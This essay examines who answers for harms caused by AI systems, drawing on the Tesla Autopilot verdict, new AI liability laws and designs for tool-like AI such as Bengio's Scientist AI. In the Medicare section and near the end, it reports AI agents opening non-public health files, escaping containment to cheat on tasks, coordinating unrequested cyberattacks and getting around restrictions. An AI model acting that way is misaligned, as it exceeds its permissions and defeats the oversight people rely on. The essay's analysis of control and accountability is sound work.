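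On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and crashed into a parked SUV and the two people standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was injured.

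CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash* reports that Tesla blames the crash on the driver's error, not the car's design. Tesla has a real case, since the driver, McGee, had taken his eyes off the road and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. But in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 33% of the fault on Tesla and 67% on McGee. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 and wrote that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

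In Florida, each party generally pays only for its own share of the fault. The victims' compensation came to about $129 million, so Tesla's third was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate for a loss.

The jury's division of blame shows what is wrong with the slogan about use. McGee used the car badly, and the jury held him responsible for most of what happened. It could still blame Tesla too, because his misuse didn't settle whether the company should have designed the system differently or given drivers better warnings.

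The verdict could still be overturned or reduced, though. In July 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed Tesla's appeal as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby, has asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, partly because it thinks carmakers shouldn't be legally required to add features that aren't standard in the industry. Florida's attorney general, supported by Alabama's and Georgia's, wants the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

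Even if the verdict stands, 33% is one jury's judgement about one crash, and another jury might have said 10% or 60%. Dividing the fault would still be a better way to think about the bank's refusal to lend to the roofer than looking for one culprit. But no jury will divide it among the people at the bank unless the roofer sues, and few people sue over a van loan.

### Three laws

Under California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the florist sued the bank in California, the bank's lawyers couldn't argue that Robin acted alone. They could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the mistake, that it didn't cause her loss, or that somebody else was at fault. The law expressly allows these arguments, so a manufacturer can still try to blame a user.

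The European Union's AI Act is more concerned with what the user is able to do. Article 14 covers high-risk AI, including systems that assess whether individuals are creditworthy. Their makers have to design them so that the people who oversee them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
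- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 adds that an organisation using such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

The loan agent would have trouble meeting this standard, because the officer can't interpret a draft correctly if she doesn't know which months it covers. But Article 14 doesn't specify how much time she should get per file. A bank could train her, give her an override button and leave the quota at 120. A court might then treat the button as evidence that she had chosen to refuse the roofer, which would make her easier to blame even though the rule was intended to give her control.

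These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. It has also abandoned a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims prove that somebody's negligence caused the harm. Medsker and Virmani call this a "regulatory retreat".

The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product, and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology's complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it.

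Unlike Florida law, the directive also doesn't let a maker reduce what it owes a victim when a third party contributed to the harm. If these rules had applied to the Key Largo crash and a court had found the car defective, Benavides's family and Angulo could have claimed all of their compensation from the carmaker. The carmaker could then have tried to recover some of the money from the driver, but the victims' compensation wouldn't have depended on whether he could pay.

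The directive wouldn't help the roofer or the florist, because it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost private data, but not financial losses from being refused a loan.

### Who answered for the Medicare agent?

All these laws also depend on someone discovering the harm. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

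Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages released by the government. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address that the agency responsible for Medicare keeps for security tips from the public. Staff there noticed the message about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email was sent, so the government caused some of the delay.

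On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney and said that the company's response was "not good enough". Sam Altman, its chief executive, had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. When the committee asked why OpenAI hadn't gone straight to ministers, Kwon said that people had been "thinking about this as a technical situation" and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts, KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports.

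Kwon's explanation suggests one way the tool view could weaken accountability even when nobody denies that humans are responsible. People who think of an agent as software may report what it did as a software problem, and OpenAI's email was about a "security vulnerability". If an employee had opened the same files, the company would probably have called its lawyers, and it's hard to imagine it using the tip line. This is only one case, and Kwon had good reason to prefer an innocent explanation. But even though he didn't blame the agent, the Australian government heard about the incident nearly three months late.

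OpenAI gave an explanation, but it probably won't face a penalty. In September the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an inquiry would consider whether the company could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). By November the federal police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to a repost on Head Topics, *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The repost also states that the agent broke no existing law. Albanese didn't answer directly when a journalist asked him about this. OpenAI also had no clear duty to report the breach, since both it and Anthropic told Parliament that notification was at their discretion, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create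 regulator after OpenAI breach*.

A law like AB 316 would have made little difference here, because OpenAI wasn't claiming that the agent had acted alone. A criminal case would still be difficult, because serious crimes usually require somebody to have intended the harm or known about it. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI meant the agent to open those files, and the company says it learned of the breach only in August.

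The Australian government plans mandatory reporting and a regulator that can impose penalties, and intends to introduce legislation in 2027. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a government review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit by developing an AI model that "engages in harmful conduct" and failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

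The proposed wording treats an AI model as something that can behave badly, which a strict defender of the tool view might dislike, but it still puts the duty on the company. Burke's comparison with a gun also implies that ignorance doesn't excuse people who should have checked, much as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue about managers. The offence would depend heavily on what courts accepted as reasonable steps, and the government hasn't yet decided whether to create it.

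### Naming an owner

Kwon told the hearing what "people" at OpenAI had been thinking, but not whose job it was to decide whom to tell. Wiles's advice to give every agent a human owner would avoid this vagueness. The same rule can apply to a workflow, the whole sequence of tasks an agent handles. Daria Hvizdalova, head of AI adoption at the software company Make, says in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running." Donna Wilczek of Basware, another software company, adds that accountability should follow "ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". This is nearly the reverse of a moral crumple zone, in which the person closest to the failure takes the blame.

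The owner's first job is to decide what the agent may do in each kind of case. In ITPro's example, an agent that handles invoices might settle a small discrepancy by itself but send an unusual one to a person, along with the supporting records. A request to change a supplier's bank details would go through a separate check that the agent can't influence.

Owners also need to know whether the people who approve the agent's work are really checking it. Hvizdalova thinks that people who approve 99% of its proposals are probably rubber-stamping them. If six of the officer's 120 drafts contain serious mistakes, she misses around five of them at that rate. But a 99% approval rate could also mean that the agent rarely makes mistakes, so the owner would still have to plant some bad drafts or have someone recheck a sample to find out.

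Naming a responsible person may simply move the crumple zone up a level, from the officer to a manager with not much more control. The bank might make the manager responsible for the loan agent and eleven other workflows, and give him two hours a week for all of them. That leaves ten minutes for each, which might be enough to read one complaint. If the directors judge him by how many files the agent closes, he will also miss his own target whenever he suspends it.

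So an owner needs the power to change or stop the workflow without asking permission or being punished for it. ITPro recommends testing how quickly people can withdraw an agent's authority, and the bank could do this on any quiet weekday. It might find that only the supplier can stop an overnight run, and that the supplier's support desk is closed until nine in the morning.

He also needs time to stop the agent while doing so can still help. If it sends its letters at three in the morning and he suspends it at nine, the florist will already have her refusal. The bank could hold all refusals until the following afternoon, giving him the morning to review the unusual ones. Most applicants would learn of their refusal a day later, and a few would get a phone call instead.

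## Can advanced AI be built so that it remains a tool?

Delaying the refusals would give people time to catch mistakes, but the agent would still make the decisions. The bank could instead replace Robin with a system that only calculates a score for each applicant and leaves the rest to the officer. Being a tool would then be a design requirement, regardless of what the bank called the software.

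### Showing the route or driving it

The distinction between tools and agents as AI designs owes most to Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky was explaining why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, wouldn't recommend an institute that hoped to build a superhuman AI with values friendly to humanity. He thought that switching on such a system would very probably end in disaster, even if a hundred experts had checked the theory behind it, because nobody could have tested it first. He considered it safer to build AI that doesn't act.

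His example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky describes a tool and an agent as programs that differ only in their second step:

1. Both calculate which action would do most to increase some quantity, using the data they already have.
2. The tool displays this calculation, with the action's likely effects and the alternatives. The agent carries out the action.

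If programmers can separate calculation from execution, they can build an AI that only calculates. Karnofsky expected this to work even for very capable AI, since practically all software could already run that way. He also thought a tool would show people its reasoning clearly and have no motive to trick them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, classed Karnofsky's proposal as a kind of "planning Oracle" in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He had argued earlier that a system needs goals even to decide how to think, for instance to choose which facts to gather. Karnofsky found this argument vague and pointed out that ordinary software searches for good answers without wanting anything.

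*Tools want to become agents* raises a more practical difficulty. If someone asks a tool for the best plan, the plan may be to use the AI itself as an agent, because it's the most capable resource its owner has. If the bank's directors ask the scoring system how to clear a backlog of applications, it may correctly calculate that the quickest way is to let it send the letters. The directors can refuse, but they have a reason to agree because they want the backlog gone.

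### Why agents sell

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay by the pseudonymous Gwern Branwen, is the best-known reply to Karnofsky. It argues that agents will beat tools both commercially and intellectually.

The commercial argument is that customers want results rather than advice. People would rather be driven to their destination than given directions. Keeping a person in the process also limits its speed. If the loan agent needs one minute per file and the officer needs four, making the agent instantaneous would cut the total from five minutes to four, while removing the officer would cut it to one.

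She may also stop contributing anything, as the human partners of chess computers did. Gwern reports that from about 2007 the humans' mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong move, increasingly decided games.

The intellectual argument is that a system learns better if it can choose what to learn from. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict human players' moves, but it became superhuman only by playing against itself. Similarly, a lending agent could ask for the roofer's summer payslips, or approve a few doubtful loans to see who repays, while a tool can use only the file it's given. Gwern adds that an agent can imitate a tool by not acting, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool if it has enough data to learn when not to act.

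Events have supported the commercial argument. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, notes that AI companies build agents because it makes business sense. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio likewise thinks most leading laboratories keep pursuing agents for the prospect of immediate profit, according to Infobae's *Uno de los 'padrinos de la IA' afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026).

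The evidence on learning is more mixed. Language models first learn by predicting human-written text, which is closer to Gwern's idea of a tool. Companies then train them further by rewarding answers that people approve of. But Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, an early model trained only to predict text, could imitate agents. So training a system only to predict text doesn't guarantee that it will behave like a tool.

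Karnofsky changed his mind too. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) lists the risks of advanced AI as the first issue. The fuller account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, explains that deep learning seemed to make the transparency he had counted on extremely hard to achieve. Reinforcement learning, which trains systems through rewards, also seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. He still saw some potential in tools, but thought them more likely than before to be infeasible.

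None of this proves that a useful tool can't exist. Eric Drexler, whose dissent is on Gwern's reading list, argued in 2019 that narrow tools would win out economically. But a bank that chooses a tool may have to accept slower or less capable software than its competitors use, and its directors will want to know what they get in return.

### A score of 61

Suppose the bank buys a system that only scores applications and doesn't draft letters or make decisions. It gives the roofer 61 out of 100, and the bank recommends approval for scores of 65 or higher. The officer has the same four minutes as before, and the score is based on the same three winter months.

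| | Decides | Gives a score | Shows its working |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the officer sees | A refusal and a finished letter | 61 out of 100 | 61 using December to February, 74 using the whole year |
| Who makes the decision | The agent in practice, the officer on paper | The officer | The officer |
| How she could find the winter mistake | By searching the payslips | By searching the payslips | By reading the screen |
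| What the roofer can learn from her | A plausible reason | That his score was too low | That the bank had counted only his slow months |

If the officer gets only a score, she makes the decision, but the score doesn't help her judge the application. She can't tell whether a 61 reflects low income, old debts or something else, so she'll probably refuse almost everyone below 65. The bank can now say with more justification that she refused the roofer, which makes her easier to blame, although she knows no more than she did when she was signing Robin's drafts.

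The change has some advantages. Nobody gets a refusal at three in the morning, and the officer has to write the letter herself. When she tries to explain the decision, she may notice that she can't, which she could easily have missed with a finished letter in front of her.

A bare score also falls short of Karnofsky's proposal, in which the tool displays its calculation and the alternatives. But even a good summary leaves things out, and Gwern cites Stuart Armstrong's warning that a summary may omit the one drawback that matters to people or present a suggestion in the most attractive light. Whoever chooses what appears on the officer's screen therefore influences her decision.

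### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, made a broader case for building tools in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He worries most about systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable at once, and wants nobody to build them for now. The essay's chapter on alternatives, *Engineering the future*, uses "Tool AI" for systems that lack at least one of these properties. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, but it isn't general or especially capable. AlphaGo is extremely capable, but only at one game. Aguirre compares tools to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger, and doesn't claim they are harmless.

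Aguirre asks for two kinds of control. People should be central to what a system does and keep the important decisions for themselves. If a system acts by itself, its makers should guarantee limits on its actions, state the probability of failure, and justify that figure. The best justification would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the program down. Engineers can already prove such things about short programs, and Aguirre hopes that AI will help them with longer ones.

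Engineers at the bank might prove that the software can't send a refusal until a person has typed a reason. They couldn't prove that the reason was good, because nobody has defined fairness to roofers precisely enough for a program to check it.

Aguirre's suggestion of composite systems would help the officer more. Engineers combine AI components with ordinary software in a way that people can follow, instead of building one opaque system that does everything. At the bank, a language model might copy the figures from the payslips, a simple program might add up the income for each month, and a written rule might compare it with the loan repayments. The officer would then decide. Only the language model would be opaque, and she could check its figures against the payslips. The engineer could show the manager the line in the program that calculates the three-month average.

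The drawback is that the written rule may miss patterns a neural network would have found. Aguirre accepts a much larger loss for society. He concedes that cures for diseases would take longer without superhuman AI, but argues that people can build such systems later, once they know how to do it safely, and that rushing could be catastrophic. This may persuade governments, but it gives a single bank little reason to move more slowly than its competitors. Aguirre would address this by limiting the most powerful AI for everyone. He also asks whether people can manage the tools that remain, and answers "a clear...maybe".

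His description of the present is also dated. In 2025 he wrote that most AI systems kept people deeply involved and didn't take over important decisions. That's harder to say of agents that complete several-hour jobs without help.

### Bengio's disinterested predictor

Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to build very capable AI that has no goals. He founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). Infobae lists Harari among the members of LawZero's board and advisory council. Harari's view that today's AI is not a tool is consistent with wanting someone to build AI that is one.

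*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, goals and the ability to affect the world. The paper's proposed "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and would only estimate probabilities. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) discusses recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated cyberattacks that nobody had requested.

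*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version of the design. Its core is a Predictor, written *Q*(*y* | *x*), which estimates the probability that a statement *y* is true given the information *x*. For the roofer, *x* would be his file and *y* might be "this applicant will repay the loan in full".

Two rules govern its training. The first is that the data must distinguish claims from facts. When the roofer writes in his letter that his income is steady, the data treats it as a fact that he wrote this, and as a hypothesis for the Predictor to assess that his income is steady. This should let the Predictor learn from what people write without imitating them.

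The second rule is that training must never reward the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. A system that the bank rewarded for profits might learn to give whatever answers made the most money. Training instead rewards the Predictor only for explaining a fixed set of data. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that separate code that people can audit would handle any actions, and a guardrail would withhold answers that it judged too risky.

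Bengio and colleagues also offer a mathematical safety argument. Under their assumptions,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

To find *R*, Bengio and colleagues imagine grouping all possible Predictors by how far their answers are from the best ones the data allow. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and *C* is the most that training could multiply this share. For illustration, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They give reasons to expect *R* and *C* to be small but haven't measured them for a working system. Their paper also specifies what sorting claims from facts must achieve but doesn't supply a finished method.

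The argument covers serious harm that would require many coordinated wrong answers or very large errors. It explicitly excludes honest mistakes caused by missing data, which are the mistakes most likely to hurt the roofer. If the bank has refused most roofers for years, even a perfectly honest Predictor might have too little data to assess them accurately.

The design would help the officer understand an answer better than a bare score does. The Predictor can return the statements it relied on, with an estimated probability for each. If one of them were "the applicant will earn as little in July as in January", she would see at once that it was wrong. But Bengio and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the more precise answer will often remain uninterpretable, just as a physicist may judge how water will flow without being able to explain the judgment. They want users to be able to ask for more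 and more detail, but the officer doesn't have time for that.

Someone could also turn a tool of this kind back into an agent. The 2025 paper describes a program that repeatedly queries the Predictor for what an agent would do next, carries out the answer, and feeds back the results. The bank could write such a program to get through its files faster. Bengio and colleagues therefore want guardrails, laws and treaties as well as a safe design.

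They also propose using Scientist AI to check the actions of other companies' agents in advance. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio told *The Guardian* that such a monitor must be at least as smart as the agent it watches. Training one would therefore take resources on the scale of the leading laboratories'. *AI Safety* (2026) adds that the monitor would still need independent verification and operational controls.

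This use might prevent disasters but make the officer's position worse. Suppose Robin drafts a refusal, the monitor finds no serious risk, and the officer receives both results. She may take the monitor's finding as a sign that the refusal is correct, although the monitor checked only for serious harm.

### Leaving control to institutions

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They doubt that this depends on a technical breakthrough or drastic new policies. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They argue that new capabilities usually take a long time to change how organisations work, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and that this gives people time to develop controls.

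Besides having a person approve each output, these controls include audits, monitoring, strict limits on what a system can access, and automatic cut-offs when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect specifying tasks for AI and supervising it to become a growing part of people's jobs.

The bank could follow this advice without replacing Robin. It could let the agent request documents but not send refusals, count refusals by trade every month, and have an outside auditor test the agent with invented applicants. The advice addresses responsibility better than the other proposals because it assigns duties to people who can change the income period and the quota. It does less to answer the roofer's question, since an audit might show that the agent treats outdoor workers badly without showing why it refused him.

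The proposal also depends on institutions keeping up with AI. Human review declined at the software company that nearly doubled its output, although its automated checks may have been adequate. The European Union has postponed its oversight rules for AI systems used in lending.

If Anyone Builds It objects, more fundamentally, that engineers can't make an AI docile just by wanting it to be. It argues that training AI systems to be more effective also tends to make them behave more like agents. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix some broken tests. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach doesn't require a docile system, since a bank can deny an agent access to its mail server whatever the agent has learned to do. But the restrictions have to hold, and the incidents Bengio discusses show that agents sometimes get around them.

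### What the officer would need

The proposals suggest what a lending tool would have to offer before the officer could fairly answer for her decisions:

- It shows which evidence it used, including the dates, and what was missing.
- It gives the main alternatives, such as a smaller loan, with the likely result of each.
- It lets her change an assumption and run the file again.
- It stops and asks when a file is unlike those the bank has tested, as the florist's was.
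- It comes with error rates for different kinds of applicants.
- It sends nothing until she has entered her own reason.

She wouldn't need to know how the neural network works, but the reasons on her screen would have to be the ones that produced the score. A composite system can ensure this for the steps that ordinary software carries out, but a language model that writes an explanation afterwards can't.

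The bank would also have to give the officer time to review each application carefully. A better screen might let her do 60 careful reviews a day, but the bank would still need two officers for its 120 daily applications. If an officer costs $360 a day, the second one adds $3 to each application, and answers would take longer.

It is harder to predict how much accuracy the bank would lose by using a readable system. It could run a readable system and an opaque one on last year's loans and compare their mistakes. Suppose the opaque one is right 96% of the time and the readable one 95%. With 120 files, the readable system would make about 1.2 more mistakes a day, and the officers would have to catch at least that many more to compensate. They might well do so, because they could see what the system had done. But last year's loans include only people the bank accepted, so the comparison would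 miss good applicants whom either system might wrongly refuse.

For some jobs, the delay from keeping a person in the loop is enough to rule out this kind of tool. Gwern points out that no high-speed trading firm could put many people in the loop and stay profitable, which made it hard for staff at Knight Capital to step in before the losses mounted. In such trading, people can at most set limits in advance and keep a way to stop the system. Delay matters less for a loan decision, since the applicant can usually wait a day.
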